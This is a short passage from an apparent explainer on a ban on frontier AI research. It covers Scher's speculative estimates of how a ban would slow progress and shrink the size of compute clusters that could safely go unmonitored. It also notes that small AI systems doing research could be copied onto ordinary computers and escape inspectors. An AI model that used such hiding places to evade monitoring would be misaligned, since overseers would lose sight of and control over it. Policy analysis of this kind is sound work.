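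A ban would also deter people who would never have been caught. Scher guesses that it would cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold yearly gain would become a gain of about 12%. After five years, the largest cluster that could safely go unmonitored would be about 1.7 times smaller, instead of 243 times smaller.

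This calculation assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do much of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. Inspectors could monitor those systems more closely than it would be ethical to monitor people. But anyone can copy an AI system, and a small one can run on an ordinary computer, where inspectors would be very unlikely to find it.
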